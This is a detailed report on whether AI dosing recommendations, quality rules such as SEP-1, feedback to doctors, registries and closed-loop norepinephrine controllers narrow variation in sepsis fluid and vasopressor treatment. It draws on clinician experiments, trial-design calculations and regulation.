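In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe hourly fluid and vasopressor doses for written cases. Each doctor saw 16 cases. Some came without advice, some showed the doses other doctors had prescribed, and some showed a dose recommended by an AI, with or without a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

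With AI advice, fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those of doctors who saw the same case without advice. The difference was 85 mL an hour when the AI advice came with an explanation and 70 mL an hour when doctors instead saw other doctors' doses. Only the two differences with AI advice were statistically significant. The averages count differences in either direction, and two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even without advice, so part of each figure is due to chance. Neither experience nor attitude to AI clearly predicted who would follow the advice.

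The advice narrowed the variation between doctors' prescriptions when the suggested dose was lower than their usual dose, but widened it when the suggested dose was higher.

A simple model shows how advice can increase the spread. Let w be the share of the distance towards the advice that a doctor moves, so that w is 0 for a doctor who ignores it and 1 for one who adopts it fully. If w is unrelated to the doctor's initial dose, then:

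new variance = mean of (1 − w)² × σ² + variance of w × d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the initial doses, and d is the difference between the recommended dose and the average initial dose. If every doctor moves halfway to the recommended dose, the standard deviation halves. If half the doctors adopt the recommendation and half ignore it, the result depends on d. With σ at 100 mL an hour, a recommendation 100 mL an hour above the average would reduce the standard deviation to 87 mL an hour, but one 200 mL an hour above the average would increase it to 122 mL an hour.

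The model treats high and low advice alike, so it does not explain why the direction mattered in the experiment. One possible reason is that a dose cannot fall below zero, which limits how much doctors' doses can vary at the low end.

### Taking part of the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes what clinicians were thinking as they responded to recommendations. Its 24 participants, all from one American hospital system, treated four patients on a screen while thinking aloud. They saw recommendations from a rebuilt AI Clinician for three of the patients and none for the other. The researchers chose cases in which the software's recommendations differed from what clinicians had most often done.

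Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid recommendation but not the vasopressor, or by agreeing with both but giving the fluid first. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation in full, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Each participant made only three decisions with advice, so chance could have affected which group some of them fell into.

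Participants chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time when they had seen it and 33% when they had not. Seeing the recommendation also reduced their agreement with the choice most senior doctors made without advice, from 63% to 50%. Participants who saw the advice departed from that majority choice in 36 decisions, only six of which fully matched the software's recommendation. The advice may therefore have made decisions more varied instead of moving them toward a new standard, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

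Some participants objected to the policy's design. Its third fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants wanted bedside information that the software lacked, such as an ultrasound or the result of raising the patient's legs. Five judged the advice by how closely it matched their own practice. This is a particular problem for standardisation, because doctors whose practice differs most from the standard would be the most likely to reject the advice.

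### When the advice is unsafe or poor

Developers can stop a policy from recommending some dangerous treatments. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician and used them to identify unsafe scenarios in which to restrict its choices. These restrictions cover only the dangers that developers have thought of, so clinicians still have to catch the rest.

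Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). Each of 38 doctors prescribed for six patients before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers invented the recommendations and made 76 of the 228 unsafe, usually by setting an extreme dose.

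Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and would either stop or seek a second opinion on 92%. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. If a real policy gave 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, doctors would at these rates stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Nearly all of these overrides would make treatment less uniform without preventing an unsafe dose, though some might replace a safe but mediocre dose with a better one.

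Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.01 µg/kg/min after safe advice and 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, so even advice that most doctors would stop can influence what they prescribe. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% versus 28%), but this protects patients only where a senior colleague is available.

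Poor advice is harder to spot than an extreme dose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this with 228 American critical care physicians and six complex cases in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Their software finds the 100 most similar patients in the Boston records and recommends the treatment after which the fewest of them died. It scored better than clinicians across 6,928 patients under weighted importance sampling, but its advantage disappeared in patients with many abnormal measurements or widely differing treatment options.

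For each case, physicians chose from a list of 14 to 16 treatments that five experts had rated. Without advice, they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case between them, and chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. The researchers randomised the physicians to see a single recommendation, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid.

| Advice shown | Top-rated choice | If physicians had always followed the advice |
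|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice differed significantly from no advice, although a single recommendation came close (P = 0.077). When physicians were given a single recommendation and it was poor, they often started from it and chose a better treatment next to it on the grid of options. If they had always followed the recommendation, treatment would have been nearly uniform and, by the experts' ratings, considerably worse. However, the cases were hard ones chosen for the study, and expert ratings are only a substitute for patients' outcomes.

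### Tests on real wards

In shadow mode, a policy produces advice from current patients' data, but the doctors treating them do not see the advice. The AI Clinician's developers did this in a study called XP1, showing batches of data to off-duty doctors. For *AI Clinician XP2*, Imperial College London planned to put the software at the bedside in four British intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but a registry copy last updated in February 2023 lists its status as unknown.

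Most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), for example, recommends either less than 2 L or at least 2 L of fluid in the first six hours. In its test data from two hospitals, care matched the recommendation for only 53% of patients. To follow it, doctors would have had to treat almost half their patients differently, and the experiments give little reason to expect that they would.

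### How variation can survive or grow

The same formula applies to hospitals if w is the share of the distance that a hospital's average dose moves. Suppose hospitals' average 24-hour fluid volumes have a standard deviation of 0.4 L, roughly what the 34-hospital study implies. The table shows the standard deviation after three patterns of uptake.

| Advice compared with the current average | Every hospital moves halfway | Half move 20%, half move 80% | Half adopt fully, half not at all |
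|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.20 L | 0.23 L | 0.28 L |
| 0.8 L lower | 0.20 L | 0.33 L | 0.49 L |
| 1.2 L lower | 0.20 L | 0.43 L | 0.66 L |

Uneven uptake does little harm when the recommended policy is close to current practice. When the policy differs greatly from current practice, early adopters begin treating patients differently from other hospitals, and variation can increase. It could narrow again if the remaining hospitals adopted the policy later.

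Clinicians may also follow the advice for only some decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians tended to accept recommendations about fluid but adjust those about vasopressors. In the 34-hospital study, hospitals appeared to differ less in fluid volume than in vasopressor use, so a policy could have more influence on the treatment that already varies less. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids but more open to it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Uptake may well depend on the stage of treatment, although five clinicians are too few to establish a pattern.

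Local rules can also lead doctors to override recommendations. If a hospital allows vasopressors only through a central line, its doctors will delay a recommended early start, whereas doctors at a hospital that allows them through a vein in the arm can act at once. Managers at the first hospital might then retrain the software on local records to reduce rejected recommendations. It may learn to recommend the delay, and the two hospitals will then have different treatment policies under the same software name.

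### What uniform care hides

If these obstacles disappeared and almost every doctor followed the policy, few similar patients would receive different treatments, so a harmful recommendation would be harder to detect. Comparisons with the few exceptions would be misleading because doctors would have had a reason to treat those patients differently.

Suppose following the policy raises every patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points compared with the alternative. Doctors follow it for 9,800 of 10,000 patients, of whom 30% die. They override it for the 200 sickest, of whom 38% die, though 40% would have died under the policy. The recorded death rate is 8 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors followed the policy, even though following it caused 196 deaths.

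Retraining would not reliably correct the error. An imitation model trained on the new records would mainly learn to repeat the old policy's advice. A value-maximising algorithm would have to estimate the effect of the alternative treatment from the few, unusual patients who received it. Comparing deaths before and after the policy's introduction helps only if nothing else, such as staffing, antibiotics or the mix of patients, changed.

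Zhao recommends continuing to monitor treatments, outcomes and overrides after software goes into use. Monitoring could show that outcomes have worsened, but it would not by itself show that the policy was the cause.

### Randomising among acceptable options

Hospitals could preserve useful evidence by letting the software choose at random between treatments that doctors consider equally reasonable. Current guidelines leave room for this in decisions about how much fluid to give after the first 30 mL/kg and the dose at which to add vasopressin. Analysts would know the exact probability of each choice instead of estimating it from doctors' behaviour, and the choice would not depend on how sick a patient looked.

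If every hospital gives the alternative to a random 10% of similar patients, treatment varies within each hospital, but the expected rate of using the alternative is the same at all of them. With 10,000 patients a year and mortality of about 30%, this split would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in mortality of 4.3 percentage points between the two treatments. An even split would reduce the detectable difference to 2.6 points.

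Cleveland Clinic is testing part of this idea in the vasopressin pilot described earlier, *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients*, which began in April 2025. Its main aim is to find out whether prompts in the electronic record can produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. A March 2026 update, *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, still listed the study as recruiting.

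The pilot's question matters because overrides make the two groups' treatment more alike. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other receive the early treatment, the difference in outcomes will be 40% of the true effect. Detecting it would take about six times as many patients as in a trial with perfect adherence.

Patients may reasonably object to software choosing their treatment at random, even if their treatment would otherwise depend on which hospital the ambulance reached. Hospitals would need ethical approval, a suitable form of consent and a way for doctors to opt out for individual patients. They should also stop randomising once the evidence clearly favours one option, which will always leave some subgroups without a precise answer.

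### A trial that randomises hospitals

A trial of whether a shared policy narrows variation should randomise hospitals, because the main outcome is how much treatment varies between them. If it randomised patients, doctors who saw the advice for one patient might apply it to patients in the comparison group.

In one arm of the trial, clinicians would see the policy's recommendations. In a second, they would give usual care while the software recorded its recommendations without showing them. A third arm would use a simple fixed rule, to test whether the learned policy adds any benefit beyond it. All hospitals would use the same version of the software, record norepinephrine doses as base, and measure fluid over the same period. The trial should also record the decisions made around each recommendation because, as The Bottom Line notes about OVISS, the choice to start vasopressin or wait interacts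 with other decisions made at the same time.

To compare the two arms, researchers would take the logarithm of the ratio of their between-hospital standard deviations. With k hospitals in each arm and very many patients per hospital, the standard error of this log ratio is about 1/√(k − 1). For an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio R at the usual 5% significance level, the log ratio must be 2.8 times its standard error, which gives:

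k = 1 + (2.8/ln R)²

If the standard deviation is halved, R is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.693. The formula gives 17.3, so the trial needs 18 hospitals per arm. For a 25% reduction, R is 0.75 and the trial needs 96 hospitals per arm.

The smaller reduction may be the more realistic target. Even if every hospital responded equally, halving the spread would require average doses to move halfway to the recommended doses. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, showing physicians a single recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8% to 27%. Other physicians moved part of the way toward it, but uneven uptake between hospitals would offset some of the reduction in spread.

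With fewer patients per hospital, chance adds to the spread in both arms and hides part of the reduction. The table shows how many hospitals each arm would need to detect a halving, using the shares of variation due to hospitals from the earlier studies (0.04 for fluid volume and 0.25 for the norepinephrine dose at which doctors add a second vasopressor).

| Patients per hospital | Fluid volume over 24 hours | Dose when adding a second vasopressor |
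|---|---|---|
| 25 | 136 | 27 |
| 100 | 38 | 20 |
| 400 | 22 | 18 |

The vasopressor measure needs far fewer hospitals, although only patients who receive a second drug count towards it. These calculations assume that hospital averages follow a normal distribution. A few extreme hospitals would make the result less certain, so researchers should check it with a test that does not rely on that assumption. They should also report average doses, since the spread can shrink if every hospital gives less.

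Showing that patients benefit would take a larger trial. A trial with 38 hospitals per arm and 100 patients per hospital could detect a mortality difference of about 4 percentage points, assuming that 30% of patients die and that differences between hospitals account for 1% of the variation in deaths. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 164 such hospitals per arm. A trial could therefore show convincingly that care had become more uniform and still miss a modest increase in deaths. The investigators should decide in advance how large an increase the trial must rule out, and an independent committee should be able to stop it if harm appears.

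Differences in treatment between groups of patients are even harder to measure. If 10% of patients were Black, 90% were White and about 60% received an early vasopressor, the 38-hospital trial could reliably detect a change in the treatment gap between the two groups only if it were roughly 10 percentage points or more. The first-day gap in the Boston records was about 3 points. Researchers should therefore publish the gap in each arm with its confidence interval. They should also report how often doctors override the recommendations for each group, since even a fair recommendation can lead to unequal care if doctors accept it more readily for some patients.

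### Regulation

Regulators can treat dosing software as a medical device even when a doctor makes the final decision. Festor and colleagues note that in high-risk settings, tools that only advise must still meet demanding safety requirements, including rigorous testing and audits by notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices under European law. Regulators also require a clear statement of the software's intended purpose. Festor and colleagues suggest that for some tools, the statement might let junior doctors use the software only if they can get advice from a senior colleague.

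In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's advice. Software that recommends a vasopressor dose within minutes, using values estimated by a neural network, would probably have difficulty meeting that condition.

Regulators can approve a device without a trial that shows a benefit. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI-enabled devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

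## Narrowing variation with quality rules, feedback and automated titration

Hospitals can also use data to narrow variation without having software choose the treatment. A model can describe usual care, reviewers can check records against a written rule, and a controller can adjust a drug's dose to reach a target that a doctor has set.

### Predicting when clinicians start a vasopressor

A model of usual care estimates how a hospital's clinicians would normally treat a given patient, so that staff can notice when treatment differs from the norm. Prasad, Reisner and colleagues (2022) built one in *Modeling of Usual Care* from the records of 589 patients with sepsis at one urban American emergency department. They trained it to distinguish patients who received a vasopressor for more than 24 hours from patients who received none for two days. In both groups, several doctors on successive shifts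 had in effect agreed on whether to give a vasopressor.

The model uses systolic pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, level of consciousness, the fluid given while pressure was low, and the time since arrival. Adding lactate did not improve it. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more a patient resembles those who received a vasopressor.

In the training data, the model gave the treated patient the higher score in 91% of pairs made up of one patient from each group at the moment of decision. This fell to 78% in patients held back for testing, but there were only 37 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 99%.

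To measure delay, Prasad and colleagues chose a score of 0.80 as the point at which patients would usually receive a vasopressor. Of the patients who received one in the emergency department, 74% had reached that score beforehand, a median of about half an hour earlier. Of those who had reached it, 39% (about 29% of everyone who received a vasopressor in the department) waited more than an hour for the drug and received a median of 2.25 L of fluid in the meantime.

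A delay of this kind is not necessarily a mistake. Some of the doctors may have preferred to continue with fluid, and ARISE FLUIDS found similar outcomes with either approach. An alert at 0.80 would also produce more false alarms in departments where fewer patients receive a vasopressor. In the study, about 65% of patients received one in the department, and the alert would have been right for 88% of the patients it flagged. If only 30% received one, the same model would be right for about 63% of those it flagged.

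The model's standard is one hospital's usual practice, so if all the doctors there start vasopressors late, the model will treat late starts as normal. Applying one hospital's model to another hospital's patients would reveal such a difference. Prasad and colleagues suggest using models this way to check whether the comparison group in a trial such as CLOVERS received usual care. They did not show the scores to clinicians, so the study did not test whether alerts would narrow variation. It also had too few patients to compare outcomes.

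### Finding the patients over whom doctors disagree

A median odds ratio summarises disagreement across all patients in a study, but doctors may agree about most of them and disagree sharply about a few. The method that Lim and colleagues developed searches for those few. It needs each patient's characteristics, the decision and the identity of the doctor or practice, and it works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the decision from the patient's characteristics alone, ignoring who made it.
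2. For each doctor, average the gaps between actual and predicted decisions, and pick out the doctors who treat more often than predicted.
3. Train a second model to find the kinds of patient for whom those doctors exceed the prediction by most.
4. Keep a set share of patients, such as the quarter with the largest predicted gaps.
5. Regroup the doctors using only these patients, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

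Suppose half of all patients with a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 60–65 mm Hg after 2 L of fluid are given norepinephrine, but some doctors start it in 70% of these patients and others in 30%. When MAP is below 55 mm Hg, every doctor starts it in about 95% of patients. The doctors who start it more often are 20 percentage points above the average in the 60–65 group and no higher than average in the below-55 group, so the method would select the 60–65 group.

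Lim and colleagues shuffle the doctors' names at random and rerun the search to see how much disagreement would appear by chance if all doctors behaved alike. The method doesn't need a separate model for each doctor, so it can be used when each contributes only a handful of cases.

They tested it on the choice of first drug for type 2 diabetes, using 3,576 patients from 176 group practices. Disagreement was concentrated in patients with reduced kidney function, for whom the standard drug, metformin, carries more risk. On new data, the disagreement measure was 0.092 for the selected patients and averaged 0.051 for random selections of the same size.

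The paper does not cover sepsis, where unrecorded severity could bias the method's results as it biases other measures of variation. The method produces a description of patients, which would reduce variation only if someone acted on it. A guideline panel could use the description to decide where a rule is missing, or investigators could use it to decide whom to enrol in a trial.

### Protocols tested in trials

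Three large trials retested early goal-directed therapy, the protocol from the 2001 trial. They are the best evidence on what happens when hospitals in different countries adopt the same detailed rule. The table uses averages collected by Macdonald and colleagues, and the fluid figures cover the period from arrival to six hours after randomisation.

| Trial | Fluid, protocol | Fluid, usual care | Deaths, protocol | Deaths, usual care |
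|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS (United States) | 5.1 L | 4.4 L | 21% | 19% |
| ARISE (Australia and New Zealand) | 4.5 L | 4.3 L | 19% | 19% |
| ProMISe (United Kingdom) | 4.0 L | 3.8 L | 26% | 25% |

The early goal-directed therapy protocol did not bring the three trials' fluid volumes closer together. Average volumes differed between trials by up to 1.1 L in the protocol groups and 0.6 L in the usual-care groups. For fluid given after randomisation alone, the differences were 0.8 L and 0.6 L. The protocol sets pressure and oxygen targets, but the volume needed to reach them depends on the patient and on how the team responds, so teams following the same protocol can give different volumes. Three pairs of averages are weak evidence, though, and they do not show how much treatment varied between hospitals within each trial.

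### SEP-1 and New York's regulations

In October 2015 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public insurance for older Americans, began requiring hospitals to report their performance on a sepsis measure called SEP-1. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025) lists its requirements. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or a lactate of at least 4 mmol/L must also receive 30 mL/kg of fluid. Within six hours, staff must measure lactate again if it was raised, start a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, and re-examine patients in shock. Missing any required step counts as failing the measure.

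A minimum dose narrows variation by raising low doses, but it leaves high doses unchanged. Suppose fluid doses are normally distributed with an average of 30 mL/kg and a standard deviation of 10 mL/kg. If doctors raised every lower dose to exactly 30 mL/kg and changed nothing else, the standard deviation would fall to about 5.8 mL/kg and the average would rise to about 34 mL/kg.

Hospitals comply with SEP-1 in only about 49% of cases on average, and compliance differs widely between them, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. None of the studies discussed here compared the spread in fluid doses before and after 2015, so they cannot show whether SEP-1 narrowed it.

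The evidence that complying with SEP-1 saves lives weakens as researchers adjust for more information about the patients. Rhee and colleagues had clinicians read the charts of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of the patients whose care complied with SEP-1, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the others. The table shows how the odds ratio for death changed as the researchers added adjustments.

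| Adjustment | Odds ratio for death with compliant care (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.98) |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 (0.42 to 1.18) |
| Plus source of infection and severity | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.49) |
| Plus details from the chart | 1.08 (0.61 to 1.91) |

The chart details included confusion, the need for an urgent procedure, and a second acute illness that made sepsis harder to recognise. The final interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

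*Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality* (Baghdadi, Brook and colleagues, 2020), a larger study with a similar result, analysed 6,404 cases at four California hospitals. For patients who already had sepsis in the emergency department, complete care changed mortality by −0.07 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 2.9). The comparison was partly between similar levels of care, because 65% of the patients with incomplete care had received five of the six steps examined. Measuring lactate within three hours was associated with lower mortality, but the patients tested promptly may simply have been those whose sepsis was easier to recognise.

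New York introduced regulations in 2013 that required hospitals to adopt sepsis protocols and report their results to the state. Macdonald and colleagues cite a large observational study of a statewide protocol in which mortality was unrelated to how long the first 30 mL/kg of fluid took, up to 12 hours after arrival. *Completion of the 1-Hour Sepsis Bundle on 90-Day Mortality in Adult Patients*, by contrast, cites a New York study in children in which completing the bundle within an hour was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.59). Both studies compared patients treated under the same rules, so neither measures the effect of the regulations.

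Critics object that a fixed volume does not account for differences between patients. Macdonald and colleagues argue that teams should tailor fluid to each patient and phase of illness. SEP-1 partly addresses this by accepting a smaller volume if the doctor documents a reason, such as heart failure. The objection is also weaker against a minimum than against an exact dose, but it applies fully to patients who need less fluid for a reason the doctor has no time to write down.

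CMS could instead judge hospitals by outcomes and let doctors decide how much fluid to give. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that CMS has adopted a measure of readmission after sepsis. However, readmissions depend on much more than early fluid.

### Feedback to individual doctors

Hospitals each report only about 20 SEP-1 cases a month, and doctors may not hear about a missed step until months later. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) tested faster feedback by randomising 66 emergency doctors at two hospitals in San Diego. A language model read each patient's record at discharge and judged whether care had met SEP-1, and expert reviewers checked the result. Doctors in the feedback group then received an email congratulating them or explaining what was missing. The other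 doctors heard only about cases chosen for national reporting, usually three to four months later.

Care met SEP-1 for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the control group, an adjusted difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Most of the gain came from the fluid requirement, which doctors failed to meet for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the control group. The share of patients who received 30 mL/kg did not rise significantly, so some doctors may have learned to document a reason for giving less. Mortality did not differ significantly, but with 301 patients the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

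The trial provides stronger evidence that feedback raises average compliance than that it makes doctors more alike. Differences between doctors accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in compliance (a median odds ratio of about 1.26). This estimate is imprecise, with about six patients per doctor, but it suggests there was little variation between doctors for feedback to remove.

### Comparing hospitals through a registry

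Michigan's sepsis registry gives hospitals feedback on how their care and results compare with those of other hospitals. Trained staff at each hospital enter data from a random sample of patients. Because hospitals differ in which patients they label as having sepsis, the staff confirm infection and organ failure from the chart, as *Association of Timely Antibiotics and Fluid Resuscitation With Increased Discharge to Home* describes. According to Malcom in *Using data to drive sepsis care*, the organisers adjust death rates for how ill patients were on arrival, learn from hospitals that have improved, and visit those that are struggling.

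Prescott (2025), in *CDC's Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements are associated with improved management*, examined whether hospitals with stronger sepsis programmes did better, using data on 35,777 patients at 67 Michigan hospitals between January 2022 and August 2024. Hospitals scored one point for each of 28 recommended features they had, such as a leader responsible for sepsis care. Scores ranged from 7 to 28, with a median of 21.

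Hospitals with higher programme scores had lower risk-adjusted mortality, but the correlation was weak, at 0.26. With 67 hospitals, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.47. Differences in scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in mortality between hospitals. The correlation with performance on the registry's own treatment bundle was stronger, at 0.42, or about 18% of the variation.

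The association with mortality remained after adjustment for hospital size, location, teaching status, ownership and membership of a larger system. Other differences, such as nurse staffing, could still explain it. The survey of features took place in spring 2024, after hospitals had treated most of the patients, so some hospitals may have built strong programmes because their care was already improving.

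Setting goals and checking progress had the clearest link with results. In *Recommended Features of Hospital Sepsis Programs Are Associated With Improved Sepsis Management*, Prescott, Heath and colleagues (2025) report that every hospital in the best fifth for mortality regularly reviewed and updated its goals, compared with 46.5% in the worst fifth. But with 28 features tested, one or two would be expected to appear linked with mortality by chance alone.

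These comparisons are little help in judging feedback, because nearly every hospital in the registry uses it. In Lóser, Horowitz and colleagues (2023), *Institutional Structures and Processes to Support Sepsis Care*, 50 of 51 Michigan hospitals reported auditing care and giving staff the results. Only about 63% of the protocols that hospitals submitted included guidance on vasopressors, so many hospitals had no written standard for auditing vasopressor decisions.

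There is also no published figure on whether Michigan's hospitals have become more alike. The range of 24% to 82% for giving the full fluid dose comes from years when the registry was already running, and without earlier figures we can't tell whether it has narrowed. Nationally, the CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices* reports that more hospitals had 24 of the 28 features in 2025 than in 2024. This is evidence that programmes are becoming more uniform, but treatment may not be.

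### Automated titration

A closed-loop controller adjusts the norepinephrine dose in place of a nurse. A doctor sets a range for MAP, a sensor in an artery measures the pressure, and software changes the pump rate to keep the pressure within the range. In *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (2022), patients recovering from heart surgery had a target of 65–75 mm Hg. Over two hours, they spent a median of 95% of the time in that range with the controller and 66% with a nurse adjusting the pump. The controller changed the rate 581 times, or about once every 12 seconds, while nurses changed it 13 times.

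Other small trials had similar results. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials with 176 patients and found that controllers increased time in the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). None of the five enrolled patients specifically for septic shock, and the study periods in intensive care lasted only two to four hours. Complications and length of stay did not clearly differ, but the trials were too small to detect anything but large effects.

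The one trial in septic shock measured how long patients took to come off norepinephrine. In *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (2008), Merouani, Guignard and colleagues randomised 39 patients already on the drug to a controller or to doctors' usual adjustments. The controller could change the dose by up to 20% every seven minutes. Patients came off norepinephrine after a median of 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours with usual adjustments. Seven patients died in each group.

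Treatment may have been shorter because doses were reduced promptly, rather than because a computer controlled them. The unit had no protocol for nurses to wean patients off norepinephrine, so doctors may have left doses unchanged for hours after patients could have managed with less. A simple nursing protocol might achieve much of the same gain. Merouani and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of episodes of very low blood pressure.

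Controllers can help staff meet a target more consistently, but they don't reduce differences in the targets hospitals choose. Suppose half of all hospitals aim for a MAP of 65 mm Hg and half for 75, and patients' average pressures vary around those targets with a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg. The total variance is 41, of which 25, or 61%, lies between hospitals. If controllers cut the standard deviation to 1, the total variance would fall to 26, but 96% of it would lie between hospitals because their targets would still differ.

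Controllers that manage more treatments build in more such choices. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* describes a system, tested in eight dogs, that also gives fluid and adds vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 1 µg/kg/min. That is at least twice the dose at which the 2021 human guidelines suggested adding it. A threshold for dogs may not suit people, but a version for patients would also need a threshold, and every hospital that bought the system might use the same one.

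### Comparison with learned policies

| Approach | Standard | Main evidence | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of usual care | One hospital's habits | Predicts decisions moderately well | Comparison with care elsewhere |
| SEP-1 | Written minimum steps | No clear survival benefit after adjustment | Review of the rule, or a trial |
| Registry feedback | Agreed goals and other hospitals' results | Weak correlation with lower mortality | Worsening risk-adjusted results |
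| Closed-loop control | A MAP range set by a doctor | More time in range in small trials | Pressure out of range within minutes |
| Learned policy | Doses with the best estimated outcome | Mostly estimates from old records | A trial, or careful monitoring of outcomes |

A learned policy has the most ambitious standard, because it is meant to find the best dose for each patient even where nobody has written a rule. Quality rules, feedback and automated titration either leave the best dose open or set it by agreement. Their standards are cruder, but a doctor can easily state one, such as "at least 30 mL/kg" or "MAP 65 to 75", and object to it for a particular patient.

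Closed-loop control has the strongest evidence for making treatment more uniform, because randomised trials measured the time patients spent in the target range. No trial has convincingly shown that any of these approaches saves lives. Learned policies have higher estimated benefits than the alternatives, but those estimates come from the kind of observational comparison in which SEP-1's apparent benefit disappeared.

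Errors in carrying out a rule are easier to notice than errors in the rule itself. If a controller gives too much norepinephrine, the monitor shows the patient's blood pressure rising and an alarm can sound. In the septic shock trial, clinicians also had to approve large dose changes at higher infusion rates. But if the MAP target is wrong, the controller will meet it and nothing will appear to be wrong.

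Even a rule that everyone can read may stay in use for years without working. Early goal-directed therapy appeared in 2001, but the trials that found no benefit over usual care were not published until 2014 and 2015. Because its steps were written down, three groups of investigators could test the same protocol independently. Investigators can test a learned policy the same way if they keep the software fixed. Retraining it on new records would create a different rule, and the trial's result might no longer apply.
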